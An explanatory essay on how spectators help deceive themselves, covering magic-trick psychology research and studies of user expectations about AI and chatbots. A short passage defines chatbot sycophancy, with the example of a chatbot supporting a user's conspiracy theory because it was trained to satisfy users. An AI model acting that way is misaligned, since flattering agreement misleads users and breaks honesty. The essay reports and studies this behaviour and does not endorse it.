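# How audiences contribute to their own deception, from stage magic to AI chatbots

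## What does it mean to say that people help to deceive themselves?

In stage magic, or conjuring, a magician makes impossible things seem to happen in front of people who know they are watching tricks. Magicians have long held that these people help to deceive themselves. Spectators fill in what they cannot see, assume what nobody has told them, draw conclusions and make choices, and some of what they add becomes part of the false belief. The *audience contribution* is the part of a false belief or illusion that the deceived person supplies, knowingly or not. Psychologists took up the idea in the 1890s. More recently, people discussing chatbots have used it to explain why users trust, believe and grow attached to these programs.

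Teller, of the American magic duo Penn & Teller, gives the best-known example in *Teller Reveals His Secrets* (2012). David P. Abbott, an Omaha magician, used to make a golden ball float around his parlour. The ball weighed only five ounces and hung from a thread. After the show Abbott would leave a much heavier duplicate on a bookshelf, as if absent-mindedly, and go to the kitchen for refreshments. Guests sneaked over, lifted the duplicate and found it much too heavy for a thread to hold, so they rejected the right explanation. Teller concludes that "nothing fools you better than the lie you tell yourself."

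In KQED's interview *Chatbots Don’t Fool Us, We Fool Ourselves (With Joshua Jay)*, the magician Joshua Jay describes a subtler case. An amateur, he says, holds up a pack and announces that it is a regular deck of cards. People immediately wonder whether it is, and want to count the cards or hold them up to the light. Jay never calls the deck ordinary. He hands it to someone to shuffle, then has that person take out a card and write a name on it. The deck may have all sorts of small things wrong with it, but the spectator doesn't think to question it after handling it and finding that it looked and felt right.

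Abbott's guests had a suspicion and went to check it, whereas Jay's spectators never form one. In both cases, people end up relying on their own hands and eyes instead of the performer's word. They had help, since somebody had to make a second ball and leave it within reach. Jay also allows that sometimes the magician alone deceives the audience, with sleight of hand or a device that nobody could have anticipated.

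Teller also writes that a lie becomes impenetrable once the magician lets people notice something on their own, and Jay puts the advantage over telling them at about ten to one. Jay's figure is a showman's estimate, not a measurement. Psychologists who have tested magicians' beliefs about their own tricks have found some of those beliefs right and others wrong.

### Effect, method and four kinds of contribution

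The *effect* of a trick is what the audience seems to witness, and the *method* is how the performer really did it. For example, a ball floating around a parlour is an effect, and hanging a light ball on a thread is one method of producing it. Rensink and Kuhn (2015), in *A framework for using magic to study the mind*, note that several methods can usually produce the same effect, and that one method can produce several effects. *On the cognitive bases of illusionism* points out that musicians can enjoy their own playing, but an illusion of the impossible requires at least one spectator.

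*Misdirection* is anything a performer does to keep the audience from noticing or working out the method. Older definitions often mention only attention. *A psychologically-based taxonomy of misdirection* (Kuhn, Caffaratti and colleagues, 2014) widens the term to cover perception, memory and reasoning. A magician acts on perception when he turns sideways so that his body hides a hand going into a pocket. He acts on memory when he shuffles the cards himself and, a few minutes later, says that the spectator shuffled them. He acts on reasoning when he gives a secret action an innocent purpose, such as reaching into his pocket for a scarf so that he can leave a coin there. Kuhn and colleagues concede that nobody has settled the definition. They also leave out *forcing*, in which the performer steers a person to a predetermined option while the choice feels free.

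Their scheme sorts misdirection by what the performer acts on. Describing the audience's part requires different categories, and the ones below are provisional and do not come from the literature.

1. *Automatic completion.* Seeing, attending and remembering fill things in, or leave them out, without any decision by the person. Example: a child watches a man pretend to throw a ball and sees it rise.
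2. *Own inference.* The person draws a conclusion from something he or she has noticed. Example: Abbott's guest feels the weight and rules out the thread.
3. *Own production.* The person makes something, whether a choice, a meaning or an argument, and then relies on it. Example: a spectator picks a card and takes it to be one that nobody could have foreseen.
4. *Knowing acceptance.* The person knows about the pretence and goes along with it. Example: someone buys a ticket to a magic show and hopes not to see how it works.

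Automatic completion and own inference roughly correspond to misdirection of perception, memory and reasoning. Own production includes forcing, and knowing acceptance requires no misdirection.

A card trick that Teller explains in the same article draws on all four. He cuts a deck a few times so that the spectator glimpses several different faces. The spectator picks a card, say the queen of hearts, and puts it back. Teller bites the deck, groans and wriggles as if the card were travelling through his body to his right foot, then invites the spectator to pull off his shoe, which has the queen of hearts inside. The deck, which he assembled from 18 ordinary packs, contained only copies of three cards, and he had planted one of each beforehand, in his right shoe, his left shoe and his wallet. The spectator assumed from the glimpses that the deck was a normal one, felt free to choose any card,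 and went along with the journey to the foot without believing in it. While attention is on the shoe, Teller swaps the deck for a normal one without the three cards and leaves it where people can check it. Anyone who does will find the queen of hearts missing and conclude that the card in the shoe came from that deck. The ace of spades and the three of clubs are missing too, but nobody has a reason to look for them.

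### What the idea leaves out

People can help to deceive themselves without wanting the false belief to be true. This differs from the more familiar, motivated kind of self-deception, in which people believe what they wish were true. If anything, Abbott's guests probably wanted to catch him out.

*The Psychology of Conjuring Deceptions* (Triplett, 1900) retells the confessions of a spirit medium who, early in his career, pushed a handkerchief glowing with phosphorus through an opening in a cabinet during séances. The sitters saw a head and face, and one of them, a doctor, said he could see the convolutions of the brain. Later the medium put a wire gauze mask in front of the handkerchief, and dozens of people recognised it as a father, a mother, a sweetheart or some other relative or friend. Triplett writes that the sitters "helped out the show with their imaginations." The details deserve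 some doubt because they come from a man who had cheated for a living. Still, these people had come to meet their dead, and that wish plainly had a large influence on what they saw. Jay meets a milder form of it after his own shows, when people who have watched him reveal a phone's passcode ask him whether to take a job in Phoenix. Such wishes can strengthen a completion or an inference, but neither depends on them, since both occur in people with nothing to gain from the error.

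In an ordinary lie, by contrast, the liar states something false and the listener contributes by trusting the speaker. If Abbott had announced that his ball was too heavy for a thread, his guests could have wondered why he was telling them. They had no such reason to question the weight they felt in their hands. The amateur who announces a "regular deck" invites the same suspicion, because spectators can then doubt both the claim and the person making it.

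### Dupe or partner

Magicians and those who study them disagree about how active an audience is. In *Magic by Misdirection*, Fitzkee (1945) treats the spectator as an opponent, the magician's "intended dupe". The magician must learn to get around the strong defences of the spectator's mind and strike at its weak places. Fitzkee considers this mind active, and gives a whole chapter to the importance of interpretation, but sees that interpretation as something for the performer to shape.

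In *Performing Deception*, Rappert (2022) considers this kind of picture one-sided. Rappert, a social researcher, took up card magic as a beginner and performed for small groups of friends and acquaintances, mostly around a kitchen table. He stopped between tricks to talk with them about what was going on. He recorded 30 sessions over sixteen months with 69 people, largely academics and doctoral students in Britain and Sweden. His case that audiences cooperate draws mainly on the first 13 sessions, in which he used only self-working tricks, which need no sleight of hand, and pretended to find the chosen cards by reading faces and posture.

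When Rappert asked how the tricks worked, people talked about what he was doing and hardly mentioned themselves. Yet they had checked that everyone followed his instructions while his back was turned, described their own moves aloud so the others could keep up, and apologised when a trick failed. One participant avoided looking at another's card in case they gave it away. In eight of the 13 sessions, people said they had held back from interfering because they wanted the tricks to succeed. One participant showed how much the others were holding back by secretly removing cards, demanding to inspect the deck, taking the cards away mid-trick and grabbing Rappert's notes. Rappert calls magic a "reciprocal action", in which each side keeps adjusting to the other, so nobody can explain the conduct of one without looking at the other.

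Rappert admits an obvious weakness in the evidence. These were acquaintances talking to the performer in person, and they gave a novice almost no criticism, so they may have been telling him what he wanted to hear. Cooperation can also explain why a trick reaches its end undisturbed, but not why people fail to see how it worked. The guests who crept up to Abbott's bookshelf were not cooperating with anybody. Even a challenge from the audience can be the performer's doing. Rappert cites the magician Pit Hartling, who recommends leaving a torn card in plain view so that people demand its restoration, which the magician has already prepared. Fitzkee's account seems more accurate about who controls the evidence, and Rappert's about who keeps the performance going.

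Cooperation also requires people to know what they are taking part in. Jay describes the spectator at a magic show as someone who knows the magician will try to fool them and wants him to. Jay thinks this agreement is missing from some dealings with AI, where a person may not know where the human element ends and the machine begins. Other users know they are dealing with a machine and carry on anyway, which is close to what the media scholar Simone Natale calls banal deception.

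A *chatbot* is a program that holds a written or spoken conversation. Most chatbots today are built on large language models, which are trained on text to produce text. *Sycophancy* is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and validate what the user says, even when it is untrue. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) also counts agreement with beliefs that the user only implies. In an example from *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026), a chatbot may support a user's conspiracy theory instead of contesting it, because developers have trained it to satisfy users. Warmth and politeness are not sycophantic by themselves. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (2026) reserves the word for affirmation that takes the place of needed correction or independent judgment.

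### How far evidence should move a belief

Abbott's guests, Jay's spectators and the users of chatbots all take something as evidence, and there is a standard way to state how much it ought to count. Bayes' rule, in its odds form, says:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. A ratio above 1 supports the claim, a ratio below 1 counts against it, and a ratio of 1 should leave the belief unchanged.

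Suppose a guest in Abbott's parlour is 80 per cent sure that the ball hung from a thread, which makes the odds 4 to 1. (All the numbers are invented.) The guest then lifts the ball on the shelf and finds it heavy. The guest thinks there is a 2 per cent chance that the ball would be this heavy if a thread had held it up, and a 40 per cent chance if something else had. The likelihood ratio is 0.02 divided by 0.40, or 1/20. Four times 1/20 is 1/5, so the odds on the thread fall to 1 to 5, a probability of about 17 per cent.

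The arithmetic is correct, and the guest was right to go and look. The mistake is the 2 per cent figure, which depends on the ball on the shelf being the ball that floated. If the guest had considered that a magician using a thread might leave out a heavy decoy, they might have put the chance of finding a heavy ball at 40 per cent with a thread as well. The ratio would then be 1, and the guest would still be 80 per cent sure of the thread. If they had thought a decoy likelier than that, finding the heavy ball should have made them more confident of the thread. Abbott provided the heavy ball and the opportunity to examine it, but the guest contributed to the deception by assuming there was only one ball. A careful reasoner can make this assumption as easily as a careless one.

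In 1894 the French psychologist Alfred Binet tried to separate what people's senses receive from what their minds add. He had two professional magicians, Arnould and Raynaly, perform before a camera that could take 30 pictures a second. In fifteen photographs of a vanishing egg trick, the hands never took the position needed to grasp an egg. The photographs did not reproduce the illusion, and Binet concluded that photography let him tell the raw sensation from the mind's interpretation of it. He also noticed that people who watch a small ball seem to pass from one hand to the other say that they saw it pass, not that they see it pass, so he called this an illusion more of memory than of the senses. In 1900 Triplett, at Clark University in the United States, tried a conjuring trick on schoolchildren and compared such tricks with laboratory work on suggestion. Interest then waned, though Rensink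 and Kuhn point out that it never disappeared. It revived in 2005 with an experiment on misdirection by Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler. Kuhn, Olson and Raz (2016) recall in *The Psychology of Magic and the Magic of Psychology* that many scientists doubted in 2005 that magic had much to offer them. By 2024 the field had produced more than 150 peer-reviewed articles.

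## How do expectations make people see things that did not happen?

Triplett tried a trick on schoolchildren that psychologists call the vanishing ball illusion. In the usual version, which Rensink and Kuhn describe, a magician throws a small ball into the air twice and follows it with his eyes each time. Then he repeats the movement but keeps the ball in his hand. Many spectators see the ball leave his hand, rise and vanish in mid-air.

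Triplett used a tennis ball, and about half the children said that it had risen towards the ceiling and disappeared. In 2006 Gustav Kuhn and Michael Land showed the trick to adults on video. Participants marked on a still picture where they had last seen the ball, described what had happened, and said whether the ball had moved up on the final throw. Sixty-three per cent reported seeing the imaginary ball, according to *The Phantom Vanish Magic Trick* (2016) by Tompkins, Woods and Aimola Davies.

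Kuhn and Land thought that the magician's gaze helped create the illusion. People who saw the imaginary ball tended to look at his eyes, and he was looking up. Later experiments make the gaze seem less important. When Cyril Thomas and André Didierjean put the magician in a mask, the illusion remained fairly strong. *Magic and cognition* (De Lucas and Duñabeitia, 2026), a review of 55 experiments and other empirical studies, reports that autistic people were easier to fool than other people. Researchers had expected the opposite, reasoning that autistic people respond less to social cues. Autistic participants looked at the magician's face about as much as other people did, but their eyes got there later and were less often on the ball at the critical moment.

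Kuhn and Ronald Rensink then left out the real throws, so the magician showed the ball and went straight to the fake throw. Earlier throws affected how many people fell for the vanishing ball trick, but some people saw the ball rise without them. The expectation therefore doesn't have to come from the performance, since spectators have watched people throw things all their lives. Magicians also build expectations themselves, for example by repeating an odd action until the audience finds it normal. Arturo de Ascanio, a Spanish magician quoted in *On the cognitive bases of illusionism*, called this "conditioned naturalness".

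Kuhn and Rensink also found that people could report seeing a ball rise without having followed it with their eyes as they would a real ball. This makes it harder to say what "seeing" the ball means.

Sound can also contribute. In 2023, Begey, Didierjean and Thomas replaced the ball with a coin. In one experiment, adding a sound to the fake throw made more people see the coin rise and disappear. In another, a sound that matched a throw fooled more people than one that did not, but it did not make the illusion stronger for those who experienced it.

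A fake movement doesn't always work this well. In the French Drop, a magician seems to take a coin from one hand with the other but leaves it where it was. Cole and Millett (2023), in *Visual Cognition and the Science of Magic*, showed versions of this move to 96 people in each of five experiments and asked where the coin had ended up. Only 21 per cent chose the empty hand. The magician's gaze, described as essential in handbooks, made no difference: nine of 48 people were fooled when they could see his face, and nine of 48 when a black square covered it. Moving the hands differently did not help either, nor did tensing the empty hand, a tip from the magician Teller.

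Cole and Millett deliberately made the trick hard to fall for, because they feared that it would otherwise fool nearly everyone. In their videos the magician opened the empty hand at the end. The 21 per cent figure is therefore a poor guide to the French Drop in a real show. The evidence against the magicians' advice is also fairly weak, because four of the five comparisons gave likelihood ratios of only 1.4 to 2.5 in favour of no effect.

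### An object that was never there

Tompkins and colleagues recruited 420 people online and showed each of them five short silent videos of a magician at a table with a brass cup. In the first four, each viewer saw him perform with only one of five objects: a silver coin, a red ball, a poker chip, a silk handkerchief or a crayon. In the fifth, he reached into the cup, took out nothing, and mimed making an object disappear. After every video, people wrote down what they had been shown.

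Of the 420 participants, 136 (32 per cent) wrote that the magician had handled an object in the fifth video. Ninety-one of them mentioned only "something" or "the object". The other 45 (11 per cent of all participants) named a particular object, and 39 of them named the one they had been watching before. The remaining six all said it was a coin, although they had been watching a ball or a handkerchief.

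People might have invented a trick because they thought the experimenters wanted one. The third video, which contained no magic, served as a check on this (in one version the magician just put the coin between his teeth), and nobody reported anything impossible. Participants also rated how magical each video was from 0 to 100. The fifth video averaged 33 among those who named a particular object, 9 among those who wrote "something", and less than 1 among those who saw no object. The second video, in which a real object vanished, scored 54, so the phantom vanish seems to have been considerably less impressive than the real one, even to people who named an object.

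Tompkins and colleagues use these results against the psychologist James Gibson, who held that a healthy, sober person cannot see an object where there is none. Their argument works only if people had the impression of seeing an object, and it is not clear that all 136 did. Someone who wrote "He took something out of the cup and it disappeared" may have seen only a closed hand and concluded that it held something. Tompkins and colleagues allow for this, suggesting that the people who named an object may have had the impression of seeing it openly, while the others may have taken it to be hidden in the hand. They used silent videos and avoided leading questions, so they did not suggest an object in words. But people wrote their descriptions afterwards, and some could have added the object while writing. The 11 per cent is a safer estimate of how many people had an impression of seeing something,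 though even that may be too high.

An expectation can change what people perceive, or only what they judge to have happened or how they describe it later. These effects are hard to distinguish using written reports. Illusions that persist while people are looking and know what is going on are better evidence that perception itself changes.

### Seeing what is hidden, and seeing nothing there

If a square covers part of a circle, people see a whole circle behind a square, not a circle with a bite taken out of it. *Filling the gap despite full attention* uses this example to explain *amodal completion*, which means perceiving the hidden part of an object as present. It is called "amodal" because no sense detects the hidden part. In modal completion, by contrast, people seem to see the missing thing itself, such as the edges of an undrawn triangle between a few notched discs. Amodal completion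 is usually correct. Tompkins and colleagues point out that a person standing behind a picket fence does continue behind the slats.

People use expectations to fill in what they cannot perceive, and magicians exploit the cases in which those expectations are wrong. De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe a trick in which a magician seems to cut a rope in half but only snips a small piece off one end. Spectators assume the rope is continuous where they cannot see it. A version adapted for people who could not see the trick was about as magical as the original, so people do not fill in gaps this way only when using vision.

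When a magician pretends to put a coin into his other hand and closes it, people similarly go on perceiving the coin there. Kuhn and colleagues explain that magicians often wait several seconds before opening the hand, so that nobody thinks back to the transfer. But when Tessa Beth and Vebjørn Ekroll varied the delay in a similar trick with a poker chip, viewers found it more magical if the magician opened the hand sooner. They suggested that the impression of a hidden object might fade. If so, a spectator may still believe the chip is in the hand but perceive it less vividly. A delay might then make the method harder to guess but weaken the effect.

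In the reverse case, the *illusion of absence*, the space behind an object looks empty even though it could easily hide something. A magician can hold a coin behind his thumb, then seem to produce it from nowhere. The paper *The illusion of absence* connects this with road accidents in which a cyclist seems to appear from nowhere because a blind spot hid the bicycle from the driver. The driver makes the same mistake as the magician's audience, although nobody has performed a trick.

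Øhrn, Svalebjørg and colleagues (2019), in *A Perceptual Illusion of Empty Space*, argue that people actively construct the impression that the space behind the thumb is empty, rather than seeing nothing there simply because no light reaches them. In their experiment, this impression could also make an object seem to float in the air. One possible explanation is that people tend not to see arrangements that depend on an exact viewpoint. A coin hidden behind a thumb would come into view if the spectator moved a little, so it takes a coincidence to hide it completely. More recently, Forster, Hazenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory perception of occluded space as empty*, found that the illusion depends on the area that the object covers.

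These illusions are unusually hard to see through. Svalebjørg, Øhrn and Ekroll (2020), in *The Illusion of Absence in Magic Tricks*, showed people several tricks up to three times and asked them after each viewing how the tricks worked. Tricks based on amodal completion or the illusion of absence remained very difficult to work out, more so than tricks based on misdirecting attention or reasoning. According to De Lucas and Duñabeitia, illusions based on amodal completion can persist even in people who know the method, and discovering the secret of an illusion-of-absence trick did not significantly lower people's ratings of how magical it was.

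The usual explanation is that this kind of perception is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that it uses visible edges and surfaces but not what the person knows. Learning that a magician has a coin behind his thumb changes what a spectator believes, but the thumb still looks the same. By contrast, a guest in Abbott's parlour who learned about the second ball would have given up the mistaken conclusion at once, because it was only an inference.

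*The Other Side of Magic* calls many elements of such tricks "essentially self-working" because they require little skill from the performer. The audience contributes a lot to these tricks, but does not choose to and cannot easily stop.

### The Bayesian account of magic

In *Magic, Bayes and wows*, Grassi and Bartels (2021) claim that one framework can cover every aspect of a magic trick. They start from predictive coding, the theory that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and corrects itself using the prediction error, which is the difference between what it predicted and what the senses delivered. What the observer already knows shapes the prediction. The "wow" of a trick is the surprise people feel when the prediction is badly wrong, and misdirection is whatever the magician does to maximize that surprise.

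A small example with invented numbers shows how this works for the vanishing ball. Suppose a spectator thinks the odds are 19 to 1 (95 per cent) that a throwing motion releases the ball. The spectator's eyes pick up no ball in the air, but the movement is quick and the view is poor, so what they pick up is only four times likelier if the magician kept the ball than if he threw it. By Bayes' rule:

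19 × 1/4 = 4.75

The ball never flew, and the visual evidence pointed to that, but the expectation outweighed it. The odds that the ball flew are still 4.75 to 1, a probability of about 83 per cent.

Then no ball comes down. Suppose one in a hundred balls that are really thrown fails to come down, perhaps because it lands on a ledge. The spectator should have given this outcome a probability of about 0.83 × 0.01 + 0.17, or 18 per cent. A common measure of surprise is the negative base-2 logarithm of the probability, which is about 2.5 bits here. Someone who had noticed the ball staying in the hand, and was only 5 per cent sure that it had flown, would have expected no ball to come down, and their surprise would be about 0.07 bits. The account therefore explains why the trick amazes some people but not others, who find it boring.

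The missing ball is also evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 1/100, which reduces the odds that the ball went up from 4.75 to about 0.05. A spectator who followed Bayes' rule would now be about 95 per cent sure that the magician had kept the ball. Many real spectators, however, still have the impression that it went up and cannot explain where it went. Tompkins and colleagues say of their own trick that people do not believe they could have misperceived such a thing, so the true method does not occur to them. That is plausible, but it means spectators treat an 83 per cent belief as a certainty, which Bayes' rule does not justify.

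The framework also doesn't predict who will be fooled. Some people saw Kuhn and Land's ball rise and others did not, and its proponents can always attribute the difference afterwards to different expectations or a different weighting of the visual evidence. Testing this would require measuring those expectations before the trick. The matching sound in the coin experiment poses another problem. If it counts as evidence for a throw, one might expect it to strengthen the illusion among people who already have it, but it only increased the number of people who experienced it.

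Illusions based on hidden objects can persist even when viewers know the method, which may be the hardest case for the theory to explain. Someone who knows that the magician will keep the ball should assign very low prior odds to a throw, so one would expect the illusion to disappear. Defenders can reply that the brain holds predictions at several levels, and that those involved in seeing are largely cut off from what a person knows. This may well be right, but without a rule for when one level influences another, the theory is compatible with the illusion either persisting or disappearing. Grassi and Bartels offer a good way to describe how expectation and evidence combine, but it is less clear that they can predict which tricks will work.

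### Expecting help from an AI

People sometimes feel better after taking a placebo, a treatment with no active ingredient, because they expect to. Researchers have looked for the same effect in people who believe an AI is helping them. In *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022), participants solved word puzzles online after reading that an AI would analyse their webcam image and pick puzzles of suitable difficulty, but no such AI existed. The description raised people's expectations, and in a second experiment they rated their own performance more highly. The description had no significant effect on their errors.

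Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance*, reported that expecting help from an AI affected people's actual performance. They attached electrodes to participants' fingers and said that an AI would read their stress and adjust the pace of a task. Participants saw a letter for a twentieth of a second and had to say which of two similar letters, such as E and F, it was. When told that the imaginary AI was active, they answered in 604 milliseconds on average and got 90.07 per cent right, compared with 611 milliseconds and 89.35 per cent when told it was inactive.

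These differences are tiny. Practice alone made people 23 milliseconds faster in the second half of the experiment. It is also unclear whether expectation caused the differences. When Kloft and colleagues revealed the deception, only 27 of the 64 participants said they had fully believed in the AI. Another 27 had been partly suspicious and ten had not believed in it at all, but the effect was no different for people who doubted. Ten is a small group, and people may misreport their earlier beliefs once they know the truth. Still, if the placebo effect does not depend on belief, it needs some other explanation.

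The expectations were more robust. Kloft and colleagues told about half the participants that the AI was unreliable and had made earlier users worse at the task and more stressed. These participants still expected to do better with it. In an online follow-up, 90 people read only the unfavourable description. Even those who had to pass a comprehension test on it expected to be faster with the AI, though they no longer expected to get more answers right. The follow-up replicated the bias in expectations but could not test for the gain in performance, because these people never did the task.

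A more recent experiment found no gain. Von Felten, Müller and Schöning (2026), in *AI Washing Inflates Expected Performance but Not Interaction Outcomes*, had 28 students click on targets with an ordinary mouse. The students believed that an AI was smoothing and speeding up their movements in one round, and that in another it was also using signals from a sensor under their left hand. The sensor measured nothing, and the experimenters staged a small error while connecting to the AI to make the story convincing.

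| | No AI | "Predictive AI" | "AI with biosensor" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected performance (1 to 7) | 3.61 | 5.57 | 5.64 |
| Workload afterwards (0 to 100) | 39.2 | 37.6 | 35.7 |
| Usability afterwards (0 to 100) | 83.2 | 82.7 | 73.3 |
| Speed and accuracy combined (bits per second) | 5.54 | 5.57 | 5.60 |
| Errors (per cent) | 9.00 | 8.21 | 8.97 |

*Averages from von Felten and colleagues.*

Only the difference in expected performance was statistically significant. Von Felten and colleagues modelled the biosensor condition on the 2022 study but did not find that people rated their performance higher afterwards, so this is a partial failure to replicate the earlier result. However, they used different questions and a more familiar task, and 28 people are enough to detect a medium-sized effect but probably not one as small as Kloft's.

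In the interviews, however, students described the "predictive AI" mouse as smoother, faster and more intuitive. One was pleased at not having to make such large hand movements, and a few reported overshooting the targets, as they might with a mouse that really had sped up. Nobody suspected a deception, even when asked. These descriptions are the closest this research comes to people seeing a ball that never flew. But the students gave them at the end, after hearing in detail what the AI was supposed to do, and the questionnaires they had filled in straight after each round show no reliable improvement. What they were told about the AI probably affected how they talked about the mouse. It may also have briefly changed how the mouse felt, but the experiment cannot show that.

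Explanations can affect judgement in a similar way. In an experiment from *Quality Without Usefulness* (2026), participants judged how large the errors in a set of predictions were. Some saw a written explanation of the prediction they were judging, some saw an explanation of a different prediction, and some saw none. Their accuracy did not differ significantly (47.9, 45.8 and 45.0 per cent respectively). Genuine explanations made people more confident. Mismatched ones seemed to do so as well, though that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = .051).

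### Expecting a chatbot to care

The best-known study of expectations about chatbots is now mainly of historical interest, because later language models have far surpassed the one it used, GPT-3. Pataranutaporn, Liu and Finn (2023), in *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, had 310 people talk to a chatbot that offered mental health support. Beforehand, they told each person that the chatbot cared about users, that it had no motives, or that it was manipulative. About half talked to a chatbot based on GPT-3, and the rest to a version of ELIZA, a 1960s program that follows hand-written rules.

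Some people did not believe what they were told about the chatbot. Zewe, in *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, reports that 88 per cent of those told it was caring came to believe it, as did 79 per cent of those told it had no motives, but only 44 per cent of those told it was manipulative. The description still affected how people rated the chatbot, GPT-3. On a scale from 1 to 7, its average rating for trustworthiness was 5.13 in the "caring" group, 4.59 in the "no motives" group and 3.81 in the "manipulative" group, according to the supplement to *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*. Ratings of empathy followed the same order. Ratings of general helpfulness and of how human the chatbot seemed did not differ significantly between the groups.

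The descriptions made no difference to how much people trusted ELIZA. All three groups rated it about 2 for trust and agreed strongly that it often said things that did not make sense, and hearing that it cared did not make up for that. For GPT-3, the most and least flattering descriptions led to trust ratings 1.3 points apart. Among people told that the chatbot had no motives, GPT-3 scored 2.7 points higher than ELIZA. By this rough comparison, what the program could do mattered about twice as much as what people had heard about it.

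Everyone in this study read the words that were on the screen, unlike the spectators who misperceive the ball, but their judgement of the motives and qualities behind those words changed. In the word puzzles, likewise, people's view of their own performance shifted while the number of errors did not. The null results of 2026 concern a mouse and a set of written explanations, so they do not refute the chatbot study, but they make it risky to assume that an expectation about AI will carry over into experience or performance.

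A chatbot also differs from a ball because its behaviour can change in response to the user's expectation. Pataranutaporn told Scientific American that people who think an AI is caring become more positive towards it, and that the AI then becomes more positive in return. This did not happen with ELIZA. The evidence for this loop is weaker than the evidence on trust. The supplement groups the conversations by the motive users ended up seeing in the chatbot, not by the description they were randomly given, so some users may have decided that it was manipulative because the conversation had gone badly. The trends were also slight, with correlations between a message's tone and its place in the conversation of at most 0.18 in either direction. If the loop is real, a user who expects kindness and writes kindly may get kinder replies, and would then be partly right to rate the chatbot as kinder.

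## Why do people miss what happens in front of them?

People sometimes fail to see something that happens in full view, which is the opposite of seeing an imaginary ball rise. Gustav Kuhn and Benjamin Tatler studied this error in the 2005 experiment that revived the field. *Misdirection* (Kuhn and Martinez, 2012) describes their trick second by second. Kuhn takes a cigarette from a packet, puts it in his mouth the wrong way round and tries to light it. The flame attracts attention, and he then seems to notice his mistake. While he turns the cigarette round, watching it closely, his other hand sinks to the tabletop and drops the lighter into his lap. He snaps his fingers, waves his hand and shows that the lighter has gone. At that moment he also drops the cigarette into his lap, from about 15 centimetres above the table.

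Kuhn performed the trick face to face for 20 people, and only two saw the cigarette fall. When he did it again, all 20 saw it. An eye tracker recorded where they looked. Barnhart and Goldinger (2014) report in *Blinded by magic* that the people who saw the cigarette fall and the people who missed it had been looking at much the same places, usually the hand that had held the lighter. Even on the second viewing, only four people moved their eyes to the cigarette while it was falling.

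Kuhn and Tatler concluded that the difference lay in *covert attention*, attention given to a place or thing without moving the eyes to it. A person at a party uses it to keep track of the door while looking at whoever is talking. *Inattentional blindness* is the failure to notice a fully visible event because attention is on something else. In the best-known demonstration, viewers count the passes in a basketball video and often miss a person in a gorilla suit who is on screen for five seconds. Kuhn gave his spectators no such task, but the story of the cigarette and the missing lighter held their attention just as well.

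### Did they really not see it?

People's reports of what they saw can be misleading, because someone who missed the cigarette falling may work out that the magician must have dropped it and then say they saw it drop. Kuhn and John Findlay checked for this in 2010 with a simpler trick, in which only a lighter disappeared. Some people watched the real video, and others watched a copy with the falling lighter digitally removed. None of those who watched the altered copy reported seeing the lighter fall, but when asked to guess, 40 per cent correctly said that the magician had dropped it.

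This makes it unlikely that people who report seeing the fall are merely guessing. But none of the people who missed the fall in the real video guessed the method, which is puzzling if 40 per cent can work it out from a video without a fall. This may be chance, or some viewers of the real video may have glimpsed a movement, worked out the rest and reported all of it as seen. The altered copy cannot rule out the second explanation, because it contained no fall to glimpse.

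Barnhart and Goldinger avoided the problem by asking a question that people who missed the event would get wrong. In their video, a magician covers a coin with a napkin and puts a second napkin on the other side of a mat. While he shows the camera the inside of a cup, a hidden string pulls the coin across the mat to the second napkin. The coin is visible for about half a second. The video stops before any magic seems to happen, and viewers say where the coin is. Eighteen of 33 people chose the napkin where the coin had started. All 33 then watched the video again. The researchers encouraged those who had been wrong to find their mistake, but six people still missed the coin.

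This time, where people looked did matter. Those who missed the coin spent more of that half second looking at the cup and less looking at the space the coin crossed. Barnhart and Goldinger point out that an eye movement takes at least 150 milliseconds to plan and carry out, whereas Kuhn's cigarette was visible for only about 140, too briefly for his spectators to notice it and then look at it. The cigarette experiment therefore shows that people can notice or miss a brief event wherever they are looking, but it doesn't show that gaze is irrelevant in general.

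Explaining missed events by covert attention can also be circular. Researchers usually infer where covert attention was from whether people noticed the event, so saying that people missed it because their covert attention was elsewhere explains little. An independent measure would help, and De Lucas and Duñabeitia describe one attempt, in which microsaccades, the tiny movements that eyes make while fixed on a point, tracked shifts of covert attention during a trick. They also report an experiment in which an indirect test of people's associations picked up information about the secret event better than people's own reports did. Some people who say they saw nothing may have registered something without being aware of it.

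### What draws attention away

Magicians believe that an audience looks where the magician looks. Tatler and Kuhn, in *Don't look now*, found that spectators tended to follow the magician's gaze even when they knew they would see a trick. Kuhn, Tatler and Cole (2009), in *You look where I look!*, then varied where the magician looked, and people noticed the secret event less often when the magician's gaze supported the misdirection.

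These experiments combined gaze with other distractions, such as hand movements. Hergovich and Oberfichtner (2016), in *Magic and Misdirection*, tried to separate their effects. They showed 120 people a video in which a performer lifts a cup and puts a large green ball inside it, with the ball in full view for a little over a tenth of a second. Five groups of 24 saw versions that differed only in what the performer did at that moment.

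| What the performer did while loading the ball | Could not explain the method, first viewing | Second viewing |
|---|---|---|
| Kept looking at the middle of the table | 1 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Looked to the side, away from the ball | 9 of 24 | 3 of 24 |
| Looked into the camera | 13 of 24 | 1 of 24 |
| Revealed a red ball on the other side | 13 of 24 | 4 of 24 |
| Looked to the side and revealed a red ball | 16 of 24 | 7 of 24 |

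*Results from Hergovich and Oberfichtner.*

Gaze alone was enough to make people miss the method. The groups are too small to rank the four kinds of misdirection confidently, but each kind clearly deceived more people than no misdirection did. The figures probably understate how many people failed to see the ball go in, because anyone who guessed correctly counted as not deceived. When asked, 45 of the 68 people who explained the method after one viewing said they had seen it, and 23 said they only suspected it. Some of those 23 may have seen it, though, because several participants thought the question was a trick.

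A study of a coin illusion seems to contradict these results. *Social misdirection fails to enhance a magic illusion* (Cui, Otero-Millan and colleagues, 2011) used videos of the magician Mac King tossing a coin from one hand to the other, or pretending to. He looked into the camera during each toss, and in half of the videos a black rectangle covered his face. Eight people pressed a button whenever they saw the coin fly across. They reported a toss 72.4 per cent of the time when they could see his face, and 88.4 per cent when they could not.

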